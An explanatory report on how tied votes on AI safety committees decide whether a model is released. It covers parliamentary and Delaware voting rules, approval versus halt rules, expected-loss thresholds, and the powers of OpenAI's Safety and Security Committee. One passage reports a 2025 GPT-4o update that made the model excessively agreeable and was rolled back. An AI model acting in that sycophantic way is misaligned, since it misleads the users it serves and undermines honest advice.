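# Tied votes on AI safety committees: what the default decides and how to set it

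## How a tied vote produces a decision

A vote is tied when equal numbers of members support and oppose a proposal. This can happen on a committee with an even number of members when everybody votes, or on one with an odd number when somebody is absent or abstains. A tie produces no majority, so the matter is settled by the default outcome, which is what happens when the committee reaches no decision. The default depends on the committee's rules, mainly on what the members vote on and how many votes a motion needs. AI companies put some decisions about new models before boards and committees, so the default can determine whether a model is released to the public.

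Suppose a safety committee of four meets about a model due for release on Monday. Two members want to release it, and the other two think the tests of its safeguards are incomplete. Under an approval rule, the company may release the model only if a majority votes for release, so the model stays unreleased. Under a halt rule, the company releases the model unless a majority votes to stop it, so the same two-to-two split means the model ships on Monday.

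### Why a tied motion fails

Many American societies and boards use the manual Robert's Rules of Order to run their meetings. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a majority as more than half, so a tied vote falls one vote short. In a training quiz from *Robert's Rules 102* (Wynn, 2025), the correct answer is that a tied motion fails, and the wrong answers include a fresh vote and a decision by the chair.

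The chair has less power here than people tend to assume. On a small board, with no more than about a dozen members present, the chair votes like any other member. In a larger assembly, the chair normally votes only by ballot or when one more vote would change the result. A yes carries a tied motion, and a no defeats a motion that was winning by one vote, because it creates a tie. An older text of the manual, *Art. VIII. Vote*, forbids the chair to vote twice, first to make a tie and then to break it. A committee of four whose chair has already voted is therefore stuck at 2–2 unless its own rules provide a casting vote, an extra or deciding vote that someone, usually the chair, can use to break a tie. If the chair holds the casting vote, the chair's side wins however the motion is framed.

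Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, reaches the same result by statute. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board acts by the vote of a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum, and the same test applies to its committees. If four directors attend a committee meeting and two vote yes, the committee has not acted. A company may set a higher threshold for either body, but the statute does not mention a lower one.

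When a motion fails on a tie, the committee has not acted, and what happens to the model depends on whether the company needed the committee to act. In a 2–2 split, members who want to ship need a third vote if the motion is to release the model, while members who want to wait need one if the motion is to stop the release. Whoever drafts the motion, or the charter that fixes its form in advance, therefore chooses which side needs the extra vote. If members vote on both motions at the same meeting, both can fail, and the outcome then depends on whether the staff had authority to release the model without the committee's consent. If the charter states whether they have that authority, the outcome depends much less on which motions are put to a vote.

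The wording of a motion does not always determine what a tie decides. When a member appeals a chair's ruling, the members vote on whether the ruling shall stand. Under *Art. VIII. Vote*, a tie leaves the ruling in place because only a majority can reverse it, even though a tie should defeat a motion worded that way. A chair who treated a scheduled release as a decision already in force could use the same reasoning to turn an approval vote into a halt vote without changing the motion, so that a tie would let the release proceed.

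### Which members count towards the majority

"More than half" has to be measured against some total, commonly the votes cast, the members present or all the members of the body. If five members of a seven-member committee attend and three of them vote, a majority of the votes cast is two, a majority of the members present is three, and a majority of all the members is four.

One company can use more than one of these. *The Case of the Insufficient Majority* gives an example from California law in which four of a board's seven directors attend a meeting. Three of them can make an ordinary decision, but creating a committee requires a majority of the authorized number of directors, so all four would have to agree.

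The effect of an abstention depends on whether the majority is counted from votes cast or from members. Robert's Rules normally counts votes cast, so an abstention has no effect. Where a rule requires a majority of the members present or of the entire membership, an abstention has the same effect as a no. Suppose four directors attend, two vote to release a model, one votes against and one abstains. The motion passes 2–1 under Robert's Rules but fails under Delaware's default, because two of the four directors present are not a majority. If the motion were instead to stop the release, the same votes would stop it under Robert's Rules but allow it under Delaware's default. Under the Delaware count, an abstention therefore always favors the default outcome. Robert's Rules gives way to any contrary law or bylaw, so a Delaware company that adopts the manual for its meetings should expect the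 statutory count to govern its board.

A committee's vote counts only if a quorum, the required minimum number of members, is present. For a Delaware board committee, the standard quorum is a majority of the directors then serving on it, which is three for a committee of four or five. Without a quorum the committee cannot act, and the result is the same as after a tie. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, the only remaining director on a three-seat board had issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that he could not validly do either, because one director out of three was not a quorum. The same principle is less protective under a halt rule, because a committee that vacancies or recusals have reduced below its quorum cannot stop a release.

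### Approval votes and objections as one rule

When everyone votes, every approval rule is equivalent to a halt rule. Suppose a committee has *n* members, each of whom votes for or against release, and release needs *k* votes in favor. If *j* members object, *n* − *j* are in favor. The release fails when *n* − *j* is less than *k*, which means *j* is at least *n* − *k* + 1. Requiring *k* approvals is therefore the same as letting *n* − *k* + 1 objections stop the release.

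On a committee of four, a majority is three votes. If a release requires majority approval, two objections are enough to stop it. If a majority is required to halt a release, two members who favor it are enough to let it go ahead. The charter rule "The committee may stop a release by majority vote" therefore allows half of a four-member committee to release a model over the objections of the other half, even though it sounds like ordinary majority rule.

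| Members who vote | Majority rule | Votes for release that suffice | Objections that stop the release | Effect of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | Approval | 3 | 2 | Model stays unreleased |
| 4 of 4 | Halt | 2 | 3 | Model ships |
| 5 of 5 | Approval | 3 | 3 | No even split possible |
| 5 of 5 | Halt | 3 | 3 | No even split possible |
| 4 of 5 | Approval | 3 | 2 | Model stays unreleased |
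| 4 of 5 | Halt | 2 | 3 | Model ships |

When all five members vote, the two majority rules give the same result on every possible split. They differ again if one member is absent or abstains and the rest divide 2–2. If the charter requires a majority of all members, further absences make the rules differ on more splits. Suppose only three of the five attend, and they vote 2–1 against release. A halt that needs three votes fails, and the model ships although most of those present objected. If the same three vote 2–1 in favor under an approval rule, the model stays unreleased.

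*The Topology of Simple Games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) treats a voting rule as a list of the groups that can carry a proposal. Each rule has a "dual", in which a group wins exactly when the members outside it could not carry the proposal under the original rule. On a committee of *n* members with one vote each, the dual of "*k* approvals release the model" is "*n* − *k* + 1 objections stop it". In one of the paper's examples, a committee of four has a threshold of three, so the first two voters and the last two both lose. A rule can prevent such stalemates, and also prevent two opposing groups from both winning, only if it is its own dual. That requires *k* to equal *n* − *k* + 1, so *k* must be (*n* + 1)/2, which is a whole number only when *n* is odd. No threshold makes an even committee with equal votes neutral between releasing and waiting, so whoever drafts its rules has to favor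 one side or give somebody a casting vote.

Supermajority and submajority rules can produce the same result, although they look like opposites. A supermajority rule requires a share of votes larger than a simple majority, which lets a minority block change. A submajority rule lets a group smaller than a majority force a result. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) gives the example of the United States Constitution's Journal Clause, under which one fifth of the legislators present in either house can force a roll-call vote. On a committee of five, a submajority rule that lets two members halt a release produces the same results as a supermajority rule that requires four approvals, provided all five members vote.

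This is useful in Delaware, where the statute provides for raising the vote a committee needs but not for lowering it. A drafter who wants any two of five directors to be able to stop a release can require four approvals. If one director is absent, however, all four of the others must approve, so one objection stops the release. A rule that let any two directors halt the release would still require two objections.

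In the extreme case of a body with two members, a majority is two, so one objection defeats any motion. Joint ventures, which are businesses that two or more owners run together, often give owners this blocking power deliberately. A reserved matter is a decision that needs the consent of named owners or their directors. Each of those owners can block it alone, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution. A deadlock clause in the contract sets out what happens when the owners or directors cannot agree. It might send the dispute to someone else or let one owner buy out the other.

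### What a release involves and who decides it

"Release" covers several steps, and a tie rule has to apply to a specific one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. The company's GPT-6 Astra model went through all three stages. An alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model stays within the limits set for it, could block internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Tests also showed that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It then planned to open the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers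 before widening access. A committee could tie at any of these points, and a charter that mentions only "release" leaves unclear whether a trial with outside testers needs a vote.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company tests a model before deployment, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and records its reasons. If the risk is too high, OpenAI withholds the model until further safeguards reduce it. This cautious default takes effect only once somebody has judged the risk too high, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the final go/no-go decision to the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and its chair settles any decision the group itself needs to make. The leadership can proceed without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so a split among the advisers cannot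 hold up a launch. The board may reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review one. If the board votes on a reversal by ordinary majority, a tie leaves the chief executive's decision in place, much as a tie on an appeal sustains the chair. The board's power to reverse therefore works as a halt rule for a model that the chief executive has cleared.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, to decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to risks that other developers already create. The policy's provisions on approval and governance contain no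 rule for a disagreement between the two officers. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", which suggests that both have to agree, so either could block a model. If the chief executive's view prevails instead, the officer's objection is only advice.

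## Working out which way a tie should fall

Whether a tie permits or blocks release, the default will sometimes lead to a mistake, either releasing an unsafe model or holding back a safe one. Which default is better depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it does.

### Comparing the two mistakes

Let π be the chance that the model is unsafe, L the loss from releasing an unsafe model, and D the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing on a tie has an expected loss of πL, because the loss occurs only if the model is unsafe. Blocking has an expected loss of (1 − π)D. A tie should therefore block the release when

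πL > (1 − π)D, or equivalently when π > D/(D + L).

Only the ratio of L to D matters, so a drafter can use the rule without putting a dollar figure on either. If releasing an unsafe model is 50 times as bad as holding back a safe one, L = 50D and the break-even probability is 1/51, or about 2%. The break-even probability is about 9% at a ratio of 10 and about 0.1% at a ratio of 1,000.

Suppose that L = 50D and that 5% of the models that reach the committee are unsafe. Releasing on a tie has an expected loss of 2.5D and blocking has one of 0.95D, so a tie should block the release, and an approval rule suits the company. If L is still 50D but only 1% of the models are unsafe, the expected losses are 0.5D for releasing and 0.99D for blocking, so a tie should let the model go, and a halt rule is the better fit.

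### What a 2–2 split reveals about the model

The rule uses the value of π after the committee has split, but a drafter usually starts with an estimate from before the vote. The two values are equal if the members judge independently and are equally good at recognizing safe and unsafe models. Suppose each of the four members is right with probability *p*. In a 2–2 split, two members are right and two are wrong. There are six ways to choose which two are right, so the probability of a tie is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)². This probability is the same for a safe model as for an unsafe one, so a tie leaves π unchanged.

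When members are equally accurate, only the margin of the vote counts. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time, who split 8–6. If both options start out equally likely to be right, the majority is right with probability 0.845, the same as after a 2–0 vote. After a tie of any size, each option still has a probability of 0.5.

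The table shows how often four such members would tie, and how much the wrong default would add to the average cost per model if L = 50D.

| Accuracy of each member | Chance of a 2–2 split | Added cost of releasing on ties, π = 5% | Added cost of blocking on ties, π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.58D | 0.18D |
| 0.7 | 0.265 | 0.41D | 0.13D |
| 0.8 | 0.154 | 0.24D | 0.08D |
| 0.9 | 0.049 | 0.08D | 0.02D |

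Members who are only guessing tie on three models in eight, while members who are right nine times in ten tie on about one in twenty. The default therefore matters most on committees whose members are least accurate.

In practice, members are unlikely to be equally good at catching unsafe models and clearing safe ones, because a dangerous ability that nobody tested for is easy to miss, while a false alarm usually requires an odd result. Suppose each member misses 40% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. The probability of a 2–2 split is then 6 × 0.6² × 0.4², or 0.346, for an unsafe model and 6 × 0.2² × 0.8², or 0.154, for a safe one. The split is 2.25 times as likely if the model is unsafe, which raises π from 5% to about 10.6%.

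For the company that started at 1%, the same split raises π to 2.2%, just above break-even, so its ties should now block. If the error rates are reversed, with 20% of unsafe models missed and 40% of safe ones flagged, a tie is mild evidence of safety. It lowers π from 5% to 2.3%, which still calls for blocking. In general, a tie suggests danger when the miss rate is closer to one half than the false-alarm rate is.

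Members also differ in accuracy. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, proved that the best rule for independent members gives each vote a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is that member's accuracy, and adds one term for the prior odds and another for the stakes. Two sides with equal numbers of votes therefore usually have unequal weights. If the two objectors are right 80% of the time and the two supporters 70%, the split multiplies the odds of danger by about 2.9, enough to raise a 1% probability to 2.9%. A company rarely knows its members' accuracy this well, which is a practical reason for counting votes equally, but a drafter may know that the objectors will usually be the people who ran the tests.

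A yes or no also doesn't show how sure a member is. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014), in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, compared voting with a rule that combines members' stated probabilities. They found that voting, even with ideal weights, is guaranteed to match that rule only if each member's evidence can take at most two values. Suppose π starts at 5% and the members, working from separate evidence, put the danger at 1%, 1%, 30% and 30%. With a break-even of 2% they split 2–2, and their combined estimate is about 11%. If the objectors had said 3% instead of 30%, the vote would still be 2–2, but the combined estimate would be below 0.1%, because all four would have found the model safer than the starting figure. A committee that records probabilities before it votes can tell these two ties apart.

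### How many votes a release should need

Choosing the default on an even-numbered committee is part of choosing how many approvals a release needs. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied organizations that accept or reject projects of uncertain quality. In what they call a hierarchy, a project passes only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. A committee can set its threshold at either of these extremes or anywhere between. With a higher threshold, it rejects more bad projects but also more good ones, so the best threshold depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of error is.

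With four independent members who are right 80% of the time, and L = 50D, the trade-off looks like this:

| Approvals needed | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Expected loss, π = 1% | Expected loss, π = 5% | Expected loss, π = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 59.0% | 0.30D | 1.48D | 8.86D |
| 2 (a tie releases) | 97.3% | 18.1% | 0.12D | 0.48D | 2.73D |
| 3 (a tie blocks) | 81.9% | 2.7% | 0.19D | 0.24D | 0.53D |
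| 4 | 41.0% | 0.2% | 0.59D | 0.56D | 0.44D |

The best threshold is two approvals at 1%, three at 5% and four at 30%. Sah and Stiglitz summarize the stakes with a ratio, which in this report's notation is πL/((1 − π)D). They show that a committee should require more than half the votes if this ratio exceeds one and members are at least as likely to pass a bad project as to reject a good one. The ratio is about 0.5 at 1%, 2.6 at 5% and 21 at 30%.

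At π = 30%, then, a 3–1 vote for release should not be enough. Three approvals and one objection leave a margin of two, and each vote of margin divides the odds of danger by four when accuracy is 0.8. The odds fall from 3 in 7 to about 1 in 37, a probability of 2.6%, which is still above the 2% break-even. A unanimous vote brings it down to 0.2%. A corollary in Nitzan and Paroush gives the threshold directly. With *n* equally skilled members, a release needs at least

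*n*/2 + ln(πL/((1 − π)D)) / (2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)))

approvals. For π = 30% this comes to 3.1, and since nobody casts a tenth of a vote, the committee needs all four. At 5% it is 2.3, which rounds up to three, and at 1% it is 1.8, which rounds up to two.

If the members were more accurate, and right 90% of the time, the threshold at π = 30% would fall to 2.7, so a 3–1 vote would be enough. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that, when members' two error rates are equal, the best rule gets closer to a simple majority as the members get more accurate. If accuracy is 0.8 and π exceeds about 84%, the company should not release the model even with four approvals, so it has no reason to hold the vote.

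### When members share evidence and mistakes

These calculations assume that members' errors are independent, which is seldom true because members of a safety committee usually read the same test reports. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that when jurors share evidence, adding more of them cannot raise the accuracy of a majority verdict above the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If a company's tests are misleading for one model in ten, the limit is 90%, however many people read the results.

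When members share the same evidence, a 2–2 split suggests that a single set of results can be read either way, rather than that two tests came back clean and two worrying. The drafter should therefore ask how often safe and unsafe models produce such ambiguous results. If 30% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones did, the ambiguity alone would raise π from 5% to almost 14%.

Correlated errors also make a committee effectively smaller. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) for the number of independent voters whose votes would be as widely spread as those of *n* members with correlation γ. Four members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent voters, and a thousand members with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten.

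Companies that use AI models as reviewers can consult measurements of how correlated the models' judgments are. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. They estimated that the correlation in the judgments behind the votes averaged about 0.6 between openly available models from different families and had a median of 1.00 between repeated runs of one model. Four copies of the same model would therefore almost never tie, and their agreement would add almost nothing to the first copy's opinion.

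Li and Hai also tested how much the voting threshold matters. They estimated each model's error rates on half the items, chose thresholds from those estimates and measured the losses on the other half. The average loss was 60.25 on their scale under majority voting. Setting the threshold by the costs of the two errors, while treating the models as independent, reduced it to 52.50, and allowing for correlation reduced it further to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement came from the kind of cost comparison made above. The correlations were still worth estimating, since they changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

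A tie remains neutral if errors are symmetric and equally correlated for safe and unsafe models, but the correlation makes lopsided votes much weaker evidence. At π = 5%, a 3–1 vote justifies release only if it cuts the odds of danger by a factor of at least 2.6. The factor is 16 if members are independent and have an accuracy of 0.8, but it may fall below 2.6 if they copy each other's mistakes. Li and Hai found that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when bad cases fool the reviewers together. *When consensus acquits* reaches a similar conclusion about judges whom an outside party may have captured. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, whose rules acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

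### Members who vote with the rule in mind

A member who knows the threshold may vote differently because of it. The best-known argument concerns juries that must be unanimous to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer pointed out in 1998 that a juror's vote changes such a verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt may therefore vote to convict, reasoning that the vote matters only if everyone else saw evidence of guilt. If enough jurors reason this way, juries can convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under majority rule.

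The same reasoning applies to a release that needs four approvals. Suppose safe and unsafe models are equally common, the two mistakes are equally bad, and each member's private evidence is right 80% of the time. In equilibrium, members who see a warning sign still approve about 45% of the time, and the committee releases 10% of unsafe models. If it needed only three approvals, it would release 3%. With π = 5% and L = 50D, members override a warning only 23% of the time, and the committee releases 2.2% of unsafe models instead of the 0.2% in the table. It also holds back almost half of safe models.

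This problem disappears when the threshold matches the stakes. At π = 5%, with three approvals needed, a member's vote matters only if the other three have split 2–1 for release. A warning would make the evidence 2–2, which justifies blocking, and a good sign would make it 3–1, which justifies release, so members do best by voting on what they saw. Under a halt rule at the same π, a member's vote matters only if the others have cast two objections and one approval. Even a good sign would then make the evidence only 2–2, which still justifies blocking, so a member who thought it through would object. Such reasoning would partly correct a badly chosen default, but a drafter should not count on members to do it.

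Laboratory evidence supports the theory's prediction about individual votes better than its prediction about verdicts. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, ran mock juries of three and six people under majority and unanimity rules. Under unanimity, many jurors voted to convict against their own evidence, as the theory predicts. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of the prediction. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, which used larger juries, found less strategic voting than the theory predicts.

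Under unanimity, members cannot express a doubt without blocking the proposal. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested an alternative in which members could vote yes, no or veto, and a proposal passed if a majority voted yes and nobody vetoed it. When favorable and unfavorable evidence was equally reliable, groups using this rule made about a third as many mistakes as groups under unanimity, mainly because they rejected fewer good proposals. When a single unfavorable sign was strong enough to settle the matter, the two rules did about equally well, and both did better than majority voting. The names of the options affected how people used them, so a drafter who adopts this rule should make clear that a veto is for strong evidence and a no is for ordinary doubt.

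All these results change if members talk before voting. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) proved that, with deliberation, the same outcomes are possible under a wide range of voting rules. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) found that discussion greatly reduced the differences between majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules and improved decisions under all of them. The threshold may still affect how long the discussion lasts. In the theoretical model in *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues), stricter rules lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and impatient members do more damage under majority rule. This favors making ties block, because members who want to ship then have a reason to keep listening.

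A committee that has shared its evidence and still splits may be disagreeing about values. Suppose all four members think there is a 5% chance that the release is unsafe. Two think an unsafe release is 10 times as bad as a needless delay, so their break-even risk is 9% and they vote to ship. The others think it is 100 times as bad, so their break-even risk is 1% and they vote to wait. The tie then provides no evidence about the model's safety. Since the members can't agree on the ratio, whoever writes the charter has to choose it.

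### The case for letting ties release the model

One argument for a permissive default is that delay can do harm. If a model would speed up medical research or find security flaws before criminals do, patients and software users are worse off for each week that a safe version sits unused. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz compared organizations where one approval is enough with those where everyone must approve, and judged the conditions under which the first kind performs better to be more plausible. In their 1988 article, they added that delay can reduce a project's value because competitors move first, as in a patent race.

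The expected-loss rule already includes these losses in D. At π = 5%, they justify releasing on a tie only if an unsafe release is less than 19 times as bad as holding back a safe model. That may be true of a minor update to a writing assistant, but it is hard to believe of a model that can break into well-defended computers. D should cover only the delay that the tie causes, so if the committee meets again in a week, the loss is a week's use of the model.

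A second argument is that rivals will release comparable models anyway. Anthropic made a version of this argument in February 2026, when it replaced its earlier commitment to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies this collective action problem as Anthropic's main justification for the change. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

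This argument reduces the loss that blocking can prevent. If a fraction *r* of the harm would happen anyway, L becomes (1 − *r*)L in the calculation. With π = 5% and L = 50D, a tie should release the model once *r* exceeds 62%. That condition is hard to meet for a single tied vote, because rivals would need to have a model with the same dangerous abilities, release it at about the same time and cause most of the harm that the company's own model would have caused. Anthropic's argument concerned a lasting pause in development, which gives up far more than a week's delay to one launch, and the company said that the situation it described had not yet arisen. The argument can also be self-fulfilling, because if every developer lets ties release models on the ground that the others will, each makes the others' assumption true.

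A blocking default can also invite hold-up, in which somebody whose consent is necessary withholds it to get something else. Two members of a four-member committee could stall a launch to protect a competing project or win a larger budget. Even one member who always objects distorts the result, because a 2–2 split then consists of two approvals and one objection from the members who looked at the evidence. With an accuracy of 0.8, that lowers π from 5% to 1.3%, and the tie should release the model.

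But a halt rule gives the other side the same power, since two members who want to ship can then block any halt. If one member always approves, perhaps because that person's bonus depends on the launch, only one approval and two objections in a 2–2 split are informative. Such a split raises π from 5% to 17%, or from 1% to almost 4%. Hold-up therefore supports the default that disfavors the members most likely to vote for private reasons. In a company that earns money from releases, those are more often the members who want to ship.

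The best argument for a permissive default is that a company can undo some releases. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively agreeable, and withdrew it three days later, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says that before the launch, evaluations and user trials looked good, but some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. The company launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. None of its pre-launch evaluations measured excessive agreeableness, so good scores were weak evidence that the model didn't have this problem.

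Being able to withdraw the update limited the damage. If a rollback would prevent 90% of the loss, L falls from 50D to 5D and the break-even probability rises from 2% to about 17%. A company could then reasonably release a model on a tied vote if it had a 5% chance of a fault of that kind. A rollback does not reduce the loss in this way when anyone can download the model's weights, and it cannot restore stolen data or make people forget how to build a weapon.

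Holding a model back is usually easier to undo than releasing it, because the company can release it later. Suppose another week of tests would settle whether the model is safe, and the company would lose a tenth of D by waiting. The break-even probability for immediate release then falls to 1/501, or about 0.2%, so even the company whose models are unsafe only 1% of the time should wait. This depends on the tests settling the question. If they do not, and the committee ties again every week, after ten weeks the company has lost the whole of D and still does not know whether the model is safe.

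## Choosing whether the committee votes to approve or to halt

Once a company has decided whether a tie should block or permit a release, it still has to write that decision into the committee's powers. The most direct way is to choose what the committee votes on, because a tie blocks a release if the committee must vote to approve it and permits the release if the committee must vote to halt it. Public descriptions of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) present its power both ways, so an outsider cannot tell whether a tied vote would block a release.

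The SSC is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that builds and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, has a public purpose written into its charter. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, negotiated conditions and agreed not to object.

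### Two descriptions of the same committee

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI dated October 27, gives the fullest public account of the committee's powers. Under paragraph 9, the Foundation and the PBC must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. Paragraph 11 lets the committee require mitigation measures, up to and including halting a model's release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

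The SSC had four members at the time, so it could split 2–2 on a launch. A tie would block the model under paragraph 9's wording but allow its release under paragraph 11's.

Both paragraphs can apply to the same launch. The committee might have to approve a release in advance and also be free to demand more safeguards or halt the release later. In that case, paragraph 9 applies to a tie before launch, and the PBC cannot go ahead because it has no approval, even if a motion to halt has also failed. This is the most natural reading if "approval right" has its ordinary meaning.

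The rest of paragraph 9 makes that reading less certain. "Effective" could mean that the right must work in practice, or that the committee's other powers amount to an approval right. The right must also be consistent with the committee's practice before the restructuring, and OpenAI had publicly described that practice as a power to delay. Finally, the right covers safety actions "as described above", and the preceding sentence is about overseeing the company's safety processes and practices. The committee might therefore approve processes, such as the rules for testing models, while individual launches go ahead unless it objects. If so, a tied vote on a new testing framework would leave the old one in force, but a tied vote on a launch would not stop it.

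Other parts of the memorandum are clearer. Paragraph 7 requires the Foundation's "prior written approval" before the PBC can take any of six corporate actions, such as changing its mission or selling material assets. Under paragraph 13, if the Foundation and the PBC cannot agree on the staff and services the PBC must provide to the Foundation, the Foundation board decides. The memorandum has no such rule for a split SSC, and it sets no quorum for the committee.

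Delaware's public summary reads more like a halt rule. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls the SSC "a critical decision maker" with the power to require mitigations, up to halting a release, and mentions no approval right. Taken alone, it implies that a tie lets the model ship. But it is only a press summary of a longer Statement of No Objection. *Not For Private Gain* (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring from the advocacy groups Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, cites both that Statement and the California memorandum as sources of the approval right, so the two states probably agreed to the same terms.

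### What OpenAI has not published

According to the memorandum, the committee's authority comes from a unanimous written consent of September 15, 2024, a resolution the directors adopted without a meeting. OpenAI has not published the consent, the contract that is supposed to create the approval right, or any quorum or tie rule for the SSC. As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, the company had revealed nothing about the contractual right, including whether it still existed.

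California's Attorney General should know more than the public does. OpenAI agreed to give his office the contract and any material amendments promptly, so the office can read any tie rule it contains. OpenAI also agreed to notify him before making material changes to the committee's authority. Changing the committee's vote from one to approve to one to halt would presumably count as material, since it would reverse the result of every tied vote.

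The Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit corporation, so the state's default rule for board committees probably applies unless the Foundation's bylaws, the unpublished consent or the contract provide otherwise. Under that rule, a 2–2 vote would neither approve a release nor halt one, and whether the model shipped would depend on whether the PBC needed approval. If the consent gives the chair a casting vote, the chair could break the tie.

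### From recommendations to delays

The committee began without any power over releases. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Its directors were Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its other members were five technical and policy experts from the company's staff. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, later became the sixth director, according to OpenAI's notice of his appointment. Six directors can split evenly, but a tie would have mattered little because the full board made the decision.

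The committee gained its power over launches in September 2024, when OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Kolter chaired it, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman and Taylor were no longer on it. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and it would have the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

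A power to delay is a halt rule, because a launch stays on schedule unless somebody votes to postpone it. The reference to the full board also leaves it unclear whether either body could delay a launch alone or both had to agree. If either could act alone, the board could still delay a launch after a tie in the committee, but if both had to agree, a tie in either one would let the model ship.

According to the same announcement, the SSC would approve a safety framework that OpenAI was building, with defined success criteria for launches. This fits the reading of paragraph 9 in which the committee approves the process and can delay individual models. The announcement came out one day after the date of the unpublished consent, so the two probably describe the same powers.

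Kolter's description supports the same reading. He told the Associated Press shortly after the restructuring that the agreements with the two states largely confirmed the authority the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). His example was the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". If that is the earlier practice that paragraph 9 preserves, the approval right may in effect be a power to delay.

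Press reports since then have used both kinds of language. Inside Philanthropy described a committee that can require fixes or delays before a model is released. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* says the committee has "final authority" over releases, which sounds more like approval. But a committee that can halt any release also has final authority, so the phrase fits either rule.

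OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not resolve the question either. It gives the final go/no-go decision to the chief executive, and it dates from April 2025, six months before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework to reflect the committee's place in the nonprofit or its power to stop a deployment.

### Whether the committee has four members or five

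The SSC still had four members in November 2025, according to O'Brien. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to keep advanced AI in line with human interests.

The Foundation did not give the new total. Five is most likely, because the announcement confirmed Kolter as chair and Inside Philanthropy had listed D'Angelo as a committee member in August. According to Not For Private Gain, Nakasone and Seligman were still Foundation directors in September, but they may not have kept their committee seats.

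A committee of five can tie 2–2 only if somebody is absent or abstains, so it matters whether any member will regularly have to sit out votes. Readers could take a note at the end of the OpenAI Foundation's announcement to mean that Christiano will. According to the note, as a Senior Technical Advisor he "will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations".

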